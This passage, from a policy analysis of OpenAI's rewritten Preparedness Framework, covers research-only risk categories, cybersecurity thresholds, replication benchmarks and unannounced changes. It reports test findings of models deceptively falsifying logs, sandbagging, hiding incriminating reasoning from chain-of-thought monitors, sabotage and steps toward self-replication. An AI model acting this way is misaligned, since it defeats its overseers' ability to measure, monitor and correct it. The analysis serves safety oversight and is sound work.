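- The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown.
- Agents have become good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. Several teams saw attendance fall at the office hours where they helped researchers with their experiments, and one stopped holding them so that it could work on other improvements. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

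That looks a lot like the work of an engineering assistant. OpenAI wrote that its findings fit a broader impression among staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers as the tasks that are hardest to automate become bottlenecks. The models were plausibly at or near High by then, although the threshold is based on impact and these figures measure only activity.

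The intern is further from High under the 2023 wording, which required open-ended tasks. A system limited to well-defined tasks could meet the 2025 threshold before the 2023 one if enough researchers use it heavily enough. The 2025 wording may therefore be stricter in this respect.

OpenAI doesn't compare the intern with the High threshold in the post. In the safety overview of the Astra card, published three days earlier, OpenAI announces the Critical rating in cybersecurity but gives no level for self-improvement. Neither announcement rates any model High in self-improvement or rules out that rating for Astra. A High rating would add no requirements for Astra, because the security controls already apply, but the public would learn that OpenAI thinks its own research has started to speed up in the way the framework describes.

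OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is closer to Critical. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. That resembles the autonomous research that would have made a model Critical under the 2023 framework. Whether it would be Critical now depends on whether OpenAI considers it superhuman. Pachocki, in an essay for OpenAI, expects that the current speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement" and calls for extreme caution. The company says it doesn't yet know how to get all the way to recursive self-improvement safely.

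If a model reaches Critical, the 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It doesn't say whether researchers may keep using that model to develop others. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, the computing power used by Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. If a halt covered only the Critical model's own training, OpenAI could still use that model to develop its successors.

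## Research Categories: risks studied without thresholds

In April 2025, OpenAI removed the thresholds for self-replication and long unsupervised operation and moved both to a new tier, the Research Categories. It added three more areas to the tier: nuclear and radiological weapons, sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance on tests) and the undermining of safeguards. OpenAI believes all five could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for a Tracked Category.

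An area can qualify as a Research Category if OpenAI needs more research before it can measure the capability rigorously, or if the capability does no direct harm but weakens safeguards that OpenAI relies on elsewhere. For example, if a model hides its hacking ability during a test, OpenAI might release it without the protections that a High rating requires.

For each area, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on better tests, publish summaries of its findings "where feasible" and give SAG the results of periodic reviews.

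Research Categories have no High or Critical levels, so no result in one automatically blocks a release. OpenAI doesn't have to test a model for these capabilities before releasing it. Stein-Perlman also noticed that OpenAI's promise to publish test results mentions only Tracked Categories. OpenAI could therefore find that a model is good at evading its monitors and not publish that result, unless the result decided whether the model was released.

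OpenAI set no deadline for moving a Research Category into the stricter tier, Tracked Categories, although it promised to review the whole framework at least once a year. In its announcement, OpenAI described Tracked Categories as "established areas where we have mature evaluations". This weakens OpenAI's incentive to develop good tests for an area, because the area can stay out of the stricter tier as long as it lacks them.

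### The five areas

| Area | What the model can do | Potential response | Place in the 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, over many steps without human direction | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a safeguards report on misalignment | Part of model autonomy |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm | Make this a Tracked Category | Part of model autonomy, and one route to Critical |
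| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create a radiological threat, or speed up access to a nuclear one without detection | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government | Part of CBRN |
| Sandbagging | Perform so differently in tests and in real use that the tests are invalid | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a conservative upper bound | No entry |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive people, collude with a monitoring model or plant flaws in safety code | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require safeguards that hold up against what OpenAI found | No entry of its own, though the persuasion category included tests for deception |

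OpenAI therefore demoted the top three areas in the table to the new tier, and replication and nuclear weapons lost their thresholds. It added the other two areas, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which received more attention than before.

OpenAI calls these responses "potential", and it is often unclear what would trigger them. The response for replication is especially odd because OpenAI would start tracking a capability it defines as already sufficient for severe harm. If OpenAI waited for a model to fit that definition, it would write the thresholds after a model had passed them. SAG can recommend promotion earlier, but the framework doesn't specify what evidence should prompt this.

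Mowshowitz wanted High and Critical thresholds for every Research Category, even those that OpenAI could not yet measure. For replication, he proposed restoring the 2023 definition of Critical and rating a model High if it could survive and replicate only when someone told it how. He would have accepted a simple test in which OpenAI tried as hard as it could to get the model to replicate.

He objected more strongly to the response for the Undermining Safeguards category. He argued that a dangerous model working against its safeguards is misaligned, and that OpenAI shouldn't consider releasing it at all. AI control means using a model in ways that stay safe even if it is misaligned. He accepted this as an additional layer of protection but called it "madness" as the main plan.

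OpenAI defines the category as an "ability and propensity" to undermine safeguards, but the response applies to a "capability and/or propensity". The strength of Mowshowitz's objection depends on which wording is used. It is convincing for a model that tries to evade its monitors on its own initiative, but much weaker for one that can do so when a tester asks, since a ban on releasing such models might soon exclude every capable one.

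Stein-Perlman thought the new tier "seems good", but he worried that OpenAI would fail to notice a model undermining its safeguards and had no real plan for this. OpenAI lists a model's behaviour in tests and the record of earlier models among the evidence that the model is aligned. Stein-Perlman replied that a scheming model might take catastrophic actions so rarely that none would happen during testing.

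Long-range autonomy matters most for the rest of the framework, because one way for OpenAI to show that a misaligned model is safe is to show that it can't act autonomously. The evidence would come from tests of long-range autonomy, but Stein-Perlman found it unclear whether or when OpenAI would run them. The LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent* similarly complained, after that product's release in July 2025, that OpenAI seemed to treat autonomy as the main capability relevant to misalignment but didn't seem to measure it. The gap mattered in practice in February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity and had to decide whether safeguards against misalignment depended on long-range autonomy.

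### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI gave two main reasons for removing the nuclear thresholds. Basic information on weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified, so nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. Building one also requires fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics, which are hard to get.

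The physical barriers are a good reason to give nuclear weapons a lower priority than biological ones, because someone with a model's advice would still have to obtain material such as enriched uranium. The classification of nuclear information is a weaker reason, and it makes OpenAI dependent on the US government, whose national security officials the company planned to consult.

Both reasons apply less well to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. These are easier to build but would usually kill far fewer people, so they might fail the severity criterion instead. OpenAI prioritized research on nuclear risks because it expected them to be much more severe.

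OpenAI continues to build safeguards against dangerous questions about weapons and to test whether its models refuse to answer them. These tests measure how well the safeguards work, not what information the model could provide without them. OpenAI can't tell how much harm a jailbreak would make possible unless it also tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, as it does for Tracked Categories.

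Mowshowitz accepted the demotion of nuclear and radiological threats. He considered biology by far the biggest of the four CBRN threats and thought nuclear risk was still getting appropriate attention. But he was surprised that OpenAI and the government hadn't yet solved the problem of classified information. He would mostly have accepted the argument that nuclear and radiological threats weren't the main issue, but OpenAI didn't make it.

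### Replication in AISI's tests

OpenAI claimed that the threat models for replication were too immature for thresholds. Mowshowitz countered by pointing to RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published at about the same time.

RepliBench divides replication into steps. A model has to obtain its own weights, obtain computing power, copy itself onto the new machines and stay there. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI ran them in a closed environment and simulated outside services where possible.

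The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

AISI nevertheless thought that these models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require a model to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps and only one try, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). The actual steps vary in difficulty. The top models did best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep their access. AISI also had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

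The UK AI Security Institute explained that a model that can't do all the benchmark's component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them. A score of 60% therefore doesn't show that a model can replicate, but it greatly weakens the earlier reassurance that models fail at nearly every step. These results cover only models released by October 2025, and later models are probably better at the tasks.

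RepliBench partly answers OpenAI's argument about immature threat models, because AISI listed the steps involved in replication and found ways to test them. It doesn't cover what a model would do after replicating. OpenAI's definition includes crimes that add up to severe harm, and that part of the threat is still much less developed.

### What OpenAI published afterwards

In the o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI reported SAG's decisions on the three Tracked Categories. Some of the evidence on sandbagging and undermining safeguards has come from tests for deception.

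Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* lists sandbagging among the behaviours examined, in particular underperforming so that nobody removes a capability the model needs for a long-term goal. In a test on falsifying logs, GPT-5 acted deceptively 3.4% of the time when the prompt stated its goal weakly and 21% when the prompt stated it strongly. In 48% of samples, the model's reasoning addressed how the environment would be graded. This matters for sandbagging because a model that recognises a test could behave differently in real use.

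In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to check whether the model had become worse. A substantial deterioration would have led to further investigation. This is a sensible use of the tests, but unlike a threshold, it might miss a series of small deteriorations.

The most worrying results came with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors check for signs of bad behaviour, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could sandbag (deliberately underperform) without being caught and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI responded by monitoring for misalignment whenever outside customers use Astra with tools.

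These tests show that models are capable of the behaviour, not that they are inclined to it, because the testers asked for it. AISI had searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its earlier tests for models that reasoned about underperforming on purpose, and found none. In a few cases a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. AISI warned that its monitor might have missed some sandbagging, and the Astra result makes that warning more serious.

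AISI tried to detect sandbagging with deception probes, which look for signs of it in a model's internal activity instead of its text. On small models, the probes kept working as tasks got harder, while monitors that read only the text became less accurate. But on a larger model doing a complex task with tools, both methods became less accurate, possibly because an honest mistake looks much like a deliberate one.

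OpenAI doesn't appear to have promoted any of the five areas. In August 2026, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised to change the framework accordingly. By November, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was regularly testing for capabilities that the 2025 version only asks it to study. It was testing how well monitors could detect a model's misbehaviour, both during training and before deployment, and having teams of its strongest models try to escape their test environments and reach the internet.

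### The case for promotion in 2026

Of the Research Categories, long-range autonomy has the strongest case for having thresholds. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, it said the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them "without a person guiding each step". That is close to the definition of long-range autonomy, which gives a cyberattack as its example. The capability is new since 2021, and an autonomous attack could do severe harm before anyone stopped it.

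OpenAI could reply that the cybersecurity category already counts this harm, so tracking autonomy separately would count it twice. That objection is reasonable if cyberattacks are the only threat, but the definition covers any High-level threat. OpenAI also needs to know how autonomous a model is before it can judge the danger from misalignment. Tracking autonomy separately would require OpenAI to measure it for every covered release and publish the results for major ones.

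The case for a threshold is weaker for replication, but still good. The main obstacle is the measurability criterion, because RepliBench tests only the components of replication. But OpenAI's automated tests for Tracked Categories also rely on proxies, with more thorough investigation when SAG asks for it, and OpenAI could treat replication the same way. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 also sets out three tiers for loss of control, a closely related danger, which makes it harder to argue that replication is too immature a threat for any threshold.

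Nothing comparable has changed for nuclear and radiological weapons. The relevant knowledge is still classified, and better models don't remove the physical barriers.

Sandbagging and undermining safeguards fit the criteria poorly, because neither is a harm in itself. Making OpenAI's potential responses to them mandatory would help more than giving them High and Critical levels. Astra's cybersecurity rating is already at the top, so a hidden ability there would no longer affect it. In biology or AI self-improvement, a model that can underperform without being caught could still stay below a threshold it should have crossed. OpenAI would need to use the conservative upper bound in those cases, but lists it only as a possibility.

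## The rewritten cybersecurity thresholds

In April 2025, OpenAI kept the cybersecurity thresholds but reworded most of them. The new wording makes a level easier to reach in some ways and harder in others, so whether a model reaches High sooner than before depends on what kind of hacking it is good at.

A few terms recur in both versions:

- A **vulnerability** is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an **exploit** is the code or method that uses it.
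- A **zero-day** is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists yet.
- A **proof of concept** is a basic exploit that demonstrates a flaw is usable. It often takes more work to make one reliable enough for a real attack.
- A **hardened target** is a system whose owners have closed the easy ways in, for example by installing updates promptly, limiting access and watching for intruders.
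- An **end-to-end** operation covers every stage of an attack, from the first break-in to the final aim, such as stealing data.

In 2023 the cybersecurity category covered the risk that someone uses a model to disrupt the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems. In 2025 OpenAI redefined it as a model's ability to help with tools and operations for "cyberdefense and cyberoffense". This follows from the framework's general switch from grading risk to grading capability. Defenders and attackers need much the same skills, so a model built for defenders can now reach High or Critical as easily as one built for attackers.

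### The two texts side by side

| Element | 2023 version | 2025 version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Makes human attackers more than twice as fast at key tasks | No such level | Removed |
| High: type of flaw | "high-value exploits against hardened targets" | "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Tighter |
| High: use of the flaw | Finds it and writes a proof of concept | Automates "discovery and exploitation" | Looser |
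| High: operations | Carries them out end to end, given a detailed strategy | Automates them end to end against "reasonably hardened targets" | Depends on the reading |
| High: wider effect | No condition | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Could go either way |
| Critical: exploits | Zero-days of all severity levels "across all software projects" | Zero-days of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tighter |
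| Critical: operations | Devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal | Same wording | Unchanged |

The 2023 Medium test covered tasks such as turning a known exploit into an attack, moving between machines on a network, and staying undetected. OpenAI reasoned that these skills are scarce because attackers learn them through experience, so a model that speeds up a professional would increase the number or quality of attacks. Medium was the only level with a numerical test of how much a model helps people. The 2023 definition of High required the model to work "without human intervention", and neither level that OpenAI kept in 2025 includes a measure of human speed.

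### High: cheaper flaws, but more to do with them

OpenAI's 2023 example of a high-value exploit was a zero-click iOS exploit, which takes over an iPhone without the owner tapping anything. Such exploits are scarce, and OpenAI expected a model that could produce them to help attackers of many skill levels. OpenAI excluded weaker flaws that attackers could already buy cheaply on exploit markets, so readers could roughly judge whether an exploit was "high-value" by its market price.

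The 2025 version drops the iPhone example and the comparison with exploit markets. OpenAI doesn't define "operationally relevant", but it presumably means useful in a real attack. Many real attacks use old flaws that the victim hasn't fixed, so the phrase can include vulnerabilities with little market value. A model that exploits those automatically could be rated High now, but would not have met the 2023 test for exploits.

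The 2025 version requires the model to do more with a flaw than the 2023 version did. A proof of concept was enough in 2023, while the 2025 version refers to automating "exploitation", which could mean writing a working exploit or using it against someone's system. Finding flaws isn't enough by itself in either version. OpenAI's security agent Aardvark had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software by December 2025, but that doesn't settle whether the underlying model met the High threshold.

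The change to operations is harder to judge because the 2023 wording is ambiguous. The second route to High was for a model to follow a detailed strategy and carry out operations "involving the above tasks" by itself. If "the above tasks" means the high-value exploits mentioned just before, the model also had to be able to produce those, so this route added almost nothing to the first. If it means the everyday hacking tasks listed under Medium, a model that could perform ordinary break-ins was already High. The Medium reading better explains why there were two routes, but the exploits reading fits the grammar better.

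The 2025 version removes this ambiguity by specifying "reasonably hardened targets". The word "reasonably" suggests a company with competent but ordinary defences, not a bank's payment system or a military network. This makes High easier to reach than under the narrow reading of the 2023 text, but adds a minimum standard for the target's defences that the broad reading lacked.

In 2025, OpenAI also added a condition about scale: to be rated High, a model must remove a bottleneck to scaling attacks. Suppose a model can break into a well-run company without help, but each attempt takes a month and a million dollars of computing power. The 2023 definition didn't include speed or cost. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI could argue that the model is too slow and expensive to remove any such bottleneck, and so isn't High. OpenAI made a similar change in the self-improvement category, where it replaced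 a task with an effect on the whole company.

The same condition could also cover models that the old text missed. OpenAI wrote that a High model removes bottlenecks "including by" automating operations or exploitation. Read literally, this wording lists the two only as examples, so a model that removes a bottleneck in some other way could also be High.

### Critical: from all software to many systems

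The clearest tightening in the cybersecurity category is the change in the Critical threshold from "all software projects" to "many hardened real-world critical systems." The old standard was almost impossible to meet. A model could find serious flaws in every major operating system and browser and still fall short because it couldn't exploit some small, carefully checked program. A model that met the old standard would almost certainly meet the new one, but the reverse isn't true. Since the other route to Critical is worded exactly as before, the level as a whole became easier to reach.

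In its 2025 explanation of the threshold, OpenAI still warns about exploits "for all software", although the threshold no longer requires them. It now says such exploits "could" lead to catastrophe, where it previously said they "would".

The change mattered when OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026. OpenAI cited Astra's ability to exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", a description that closely follows the 2025 wording. That ability alone would not have met the 2023 threshold, which required a model to be able to exploit all software, or to devise and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal.

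The results for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI also rated Critical, illustrate the gap between "many" and "all". According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel of Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, and that 588 of these were previously unknown. The model also found 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity. Linux and Firefox are widely used and well defended, but they are far from all the programs that fit that description.

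### Three invented models

Three imaginary models show how the rewrite affects different kinds of hacking ability:

- **The assistant** makes professional attackers slightly more than twice as fast, but can't complete an attack by itself.
- **The intruder** gets a company's name, breaks into its network and copies its files without human help. It uses known methods, and succeeds against ordinary companies with up-to-date software and standard monitoring.
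- **The exploit writer** finds an unknown flaw in a phone's software and writes a proof of concept that takes control of the phone without the owner doing anything. It can't run the rest of a spying operation, such as staying hidden and sending data out.

| Model | 2023 version | 2025 version | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Medium | Below High | Same release rule, but no label |
| Intruder | Medium or High, depending on the reading | Probably High | Tighter or unchanged |
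| Exploit writer | High | Probably High, but open to argument | Unchanged or looser |

OpenAI could release the assistant without special safeguards under either version of the framework. It could argue that doubling attackers' speed removes a bottleneck, but halving the time seems to fall short of removing one. The loss of the Medium label matters less than it might, because OpenAI had based its scores mostly on hacking puzzles, not on timing human attackers.

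The intruder's rating may have changed the most. If the 2023 text required high-value exploits for both routes to High, the intruder was only Medium, and OpenAI could have released it without reducing its risk. Under the 2025 version, it is High unless it is too expensive to use at scale, because it automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. At High, OpenAI would need security controls, safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and safeguards against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. The intruder isn't Critical in either version because its methods aren't novel.

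The 2023 text is stricter on the exploit writer, which closely matches OpenAI's own example from that year and needs only a proof of concept to be rated High. Under the 2025 text, someone could object that a proof of concept demonstrates the flaw without fully exploiting it, or that a single phone exploit doesn't help attackers scale up. The better answer is that a shortage of good exploits is itself a bottleneck, as OpenAI argued in 2023, but the company would now have to make that argument instead of simply applying the definition.

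Breaking into ordinary networks by combining known methods seems easier than finding a new way into a modern phone, so models are likely to learn it first. The ability to break into ordinary networks therefore probably has more effect on how many models reach High. If models do learn in that order, the 2025 version would usually have classified an improving series of models as High at the same point as the 2023 version or sooner.

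### Stein-Perlman's objections

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially those for cybersecurity. He called the High threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". He objected that High requires "automating", because models might greatly strengthen human attackers before they could replace them.

The 2025 wording is vague because OpenAI doesn't define "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" or "bottlenecks". The 2023 wording had vague phrases too, but outsiders could check a rating against its iPhone example and its comparison with exploit markets. The broader 2025 language can cover more models, and it also gives the Safety Advisory Group more room to decide that a particular model doesn't meet the threshold.

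The objection to "automating" is important because a model can increase the danger even if a person still directs every attack. If it makes 1,000 skilled attackers five times as productive, they can do the work of 5,000. OpenAI's High threshold for biology instead depends on how much the model helps a novice.

The gap that Stein-Perlman identified already existed in the 2023 version, which would also have rated such a model Medium and let OpenAI release it. OpenAI could now use the phrase "including by" to treat the model as High, although the accompanying risk description again focuses on automating and scaling attacks. However, the 2025 rewrite removed the 2023 test that would have measured this gap.

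Eight months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) described High in a way that partly answers him. A model qualifies if it can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or if it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites, which is a much lower requirement than automating them.

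This description differs from the framework's wording and would change the result for all three invented models. The assistant might now be High, if doubling an expert's speed in a complex intrusion counts as meaningful assistance. The intruder might no longer be High, because its attacks could be too simple or too easy to notice. The exploit writer would be High if its proof of concept worked remotely and reliably. OpenAI presented the description as an explanation of the existing threshold and didn't change the framework's text, so a reader can't tell which wording SAG would follow in a close case.

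Close cases were already becoming less important in practice by then. In the same post, OpenAI reported that scores on hacking puzzles had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It was therefore planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. If OpenAI does this consistently, it will prepare safeguards even for a model whose exact level is in doubt.

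Stein-Perlman thought misuse in cybersecurity was relatively low-stakes for models that OpenAI runs on its own servers, because he expected small-scale misuse to come first, and OpenAI could withdraw the model once it noticed. This reasoning applies to misuse by customers, but not to a stolen model or one that misbehaves inside the company. A High rating in cybersecurity also triggers safeguards against misalignment, which would come too late if the wording set the threshold too high.

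### How many models the new text catches

OpenAI's later ratings suggest that High was within reach. In April 2025, o3 and o4-mini were still below High in cybersecurity. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, so the level no longer applies only to OpenAI's most capable models. None of the three reached High in AI self-improvement.

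These ratings are limited evidence about the effect of the new wording, because models became much better at hacking during those fifteen months and OpenAI might have rated the same ones High under the 2023 version. "Treating" a model as High can also be a precaution rather than a finding that it meets the definition. The ratings show that the threshold had practical consequences, but the case that the new wording covers more models still depends on comparing the texts.

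In his review of the 2025 version, Mowshowitz called the cybersecurity thresholds "reworded but essentially unchanged". That is reasonable for High if the old text is read broadly, since the changes partly cancel out, but it understates the change to Critical, where "many" is a much weaker requirement than "all". He still worried that High might be set too high and that a model could move quickly from High to Critical.

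The new wording may have made his concern about speed more serious. It clearly lowered the Critical threshold but lowered High only for some models, which narrows the gap between them. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated Astra Critical about seven months later, in September. A lower Critical threshold gives earlier warning of a very dangerous model, but leaves less time after a model reaches High to build the safeguards that Critical requires.

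## Changes missing from the change log and unannounced edits to other pages

The change from "all" to "many" made Critical easier to reach in cybersecurity, but OpenAI left it out of the twelve-item list of changes in the appendix to the April 2025 version. OpenAI introduced the items as "key changes", so it didn't claim that the list was complete. Still, few readers will compare a 27-page document with a 21-page one line by line, and Mowshowitz warned his readers not to rely on the appendix as a change log.

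### What OpenAI listed

Most of the change log entries cover new material, such as the five criteria, the Research Categories and the general definitions of High and Critical. One introduces the Safeguards Report and its counterpart, the Capabilities Report, an internal document on what a model can do. OpenAI also listed the removal of the Low and Medium levels, persuasion, the nuclear and radiological thresholds, the repeat tests on the safeguarded model, and safety drills.

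OpenAI wrote that it would "deprioritize" the drills, but the document contains no other mention of them. In 2023 it had planned for SAG to call a drill at least once a year, so that staff could practise for a fast-moving emergency and build "muscle memory". It had also planned to work out how to test the company's response against "the pressures of our business or our culture".

OpenAI replaced the drills with continuous red-teaming, in which people or AI models attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. OpenAI now has its strongest models attack its containment systems, which is a demanding test of the technology. Red-teaming can show whether a monitor detects a jailbreak, but it doesn't give staff the practice that the drills were meant to provide. A drill tests whether the employee who receives the alarm knows who can shut the model down, and whether that person would do it a week before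 a launch.

### Adler's finding on fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the framework no longer required the company to test fine-tuned models for safety, a change OpenAI had not listed in its change log. In a post on X that Goldman and Kahn quoted, he accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was still "overall happy" with the update, which he said was probably a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required".

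In 2023, OpenAI promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" as well as the base model. For biology, this could mean training a copy of the model on laboratory protocols and measuring how much it could help someone make a pathogen. In the 2025 version, OpenAI says it should tailor its tests to the access outsiders will have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

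OpenAI still tests a version of each model that almost never refuses, and it may have to make a separate variant to do so. This keeps refusals from hiding what a model can do, but unlike the 2023 test, it does not reveal skills that the model would gain from a little extra training.

Suppose a model scores 60 on a biology test where 70 indicates High, but scores 75 after a week of training on laboratory protocols. The 2023 version would have required OpenAI to consider the 75. Under the 2025 version, if OpenAI runs the model only on its own servers and lets nobody fine-tune it, OpenAI may have only the 60. It could then rate the model below High and not apply the security controls that High requires. Someone who stole the weights could do the extra training and get the more dangerous version.

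OpenAI could answer that customers can't retrain a model on its servers, so testing a fine-tuned copy would overstate what they could do with it. Training a separate copy for each danger also takes time, and the company was releasing models more often. The new text gives the release of weights only as an example. If OpenAI let customers fine-tune a model through its own service, the reference to expected access should require a similar test. The scope clause also lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes that can bring an existing model back under the framework.

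That is a good answer for ordinary customers, but it doesn't cover theft. It also gives up some safety margin, because OpenAI's tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and testing a fine-tuned copy would have given some idea of how much more the model could do.

In the closest change log entry, OpenAI lists "more detail on our capability elicitation approach" (elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do), but does not say that one of its tests had become conditional. This change loosened the framework for models that OpenAI keeps on its own servers.

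Adler's complaint, as Goldman and Kahn reported it, could also be about fine-tuned models that OpenAI releases as products. The footnote that ordinarily exempts derived models from additional safety measures is relevant to those models.

### The Preparedness team's missing duties

Several of the other omissions come from the removal of one list. In 2023, OpenAI gave its Preparedness team five continuing duties: to update the scorecard, watch for unknown risks, check that the risk levels were still appropriate, forecast changes in risk, and write a monthly report. The 2025 version doesn't name the team or assign it these duties, though OpenAI may have kept the team and all of its work.

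| 2023 commitment | 2025 wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test copies fine-tuned for misuse | Fine-tune them if outsiders will have that access | Weakened |
| Report monthly to SAG, leadership and the board | Send SAG a Capabilities Report before each covered release | Monthly report vanished |
| Forecast changes in risk levels | Some duties depend on forecasts, but no one has to make them regularly | Weakened |
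| Search continually for unknown risks | Review the categories periodically and the framework yearly | Search vanished, partly moved into reviews |
| Keep an up-to-date scorecard | Publish results for "major deployments" | Moved to system cards |
| Have outsiders audit results and mitigations | Arrange outside tests "when available and feasible" | Weakened |
| Send the board documents without its having to ask | Give a board committee "visibility" and let it require reports | Weakened |
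| Let staff see reports and decisions, with redactions | Let staff request a summary | Weakened |

The loss of the monthly report matters most between releases. A Capabilities Report is due when OpenAI has a product ready to launch, which is when a bad result would hurt the company most. The monthly report was due regardless of launches, and it went to the board as well as to SAG. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI could use a model internally for months without having to produce a scheduled report on it, unless the model counts as a significant new agent or OpenAI selects it for testing during development.

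The 2023 promise was also fairly easy to weaken, because the SAG chair, OpenAI's leadership or the board could change how often the report appeared without editing the framework. A Capabilities Report is probably more useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, because it examines that model closely, but OpenAI could have kept both reports.

Forecasting was more prominent in 2023, when OpenAI included it in the first of the framework's five key elements. The aim was to allow enough time for slow measures, such as better security. In the 2025 version, OpenAI still requires extra safeguards for a model that it forecasts will reach Critical, and promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. However, OpenAI doesn't specify who makes the forecasts that these duties depend on.

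OpenAI partly replaced its search for unknown risks with what it calls a "holistic risk assessment", which draws on internal research and outside experts. OpenAI mentions this process in the first entry of the change log but doesn't say that it dropped the separate search. Stein-Perlman, who was glad the search was gone, and Mowshowitz, who was not, both had to notice the removal themselves.

OpenAI also dropped its requirement for dependable evidence that a Critical model won't start Critical-level tasks without being told to. In the 2025 version, evidence of alignment was one of several arguments OpenAI could use for the safety of a High model, alongside monitoring and restricted permissions. OpenAI hadn't yet set a standard for Critical models. It could have included the old requirement in that standard, but the text didn't oblige it to.

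The change log also leaves out some improvements. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised to investigate employees' reports of violations, to review the framework at least once a year, and to publish test results for major releases. These omissions make deliberate concealment less likely, since a company trying to look good would have mentioned the improvements. Whoever wrote the log may have chosen the changes that seemed most important.

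Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks. OpenAI should therefore have to explain more about the rewrite that Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### From audits to optional outside tests

In 2023, OpenAI wrote that independent third parties "will" audit its test results and mitigations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods. Under the 2025 version, if OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing, it works with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". Its Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to ask independent experts for their opinion.

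The new wording is less firm and also describes a different activity. An auditor checks whether OpenAI reported its own results accurately, while an outside evaluator runs new tests on the model and may never see OpenAI's results. The 2025 version adds a provision for regular outside security audits, but these concern the protection of High models from theft.

The earlier promise was weaker than the word "will" suggests. OpenAI set no minimum frequency for audits, so it could have gone years without one and still claimed to be following the text. But it could not have claimed that audits were unnecessary, and it can now decide that a release doesn't warrant outside tests. Mowshowitz also expected OpenAI to give outsiders very little time and then ignore worrying results.

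OpenAI later gave outsiders more access than the 2025 version requires. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A team of six from Apollo is to work inside the company for four months, with access to unreleased models and relevant training data. The team will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect this.

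Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but thought the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give outsiders the same access as employees.

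These agreements are an improvement in practice, but they don't restore the audit clause. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, not on whether OpenAI scored its models correctly against the thresholds. The agreements are also separate from the framework, so OpenAI could let them lapse without changing the framework.

### How trackers find an edit

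Anyone can compare the two versions of the framework because OpenAI published the second at a new address and left the first online. An edit to an ordinary web page is harder to spot because the new text replaces the old, and comparing them requires a saved copy of the earlier page.

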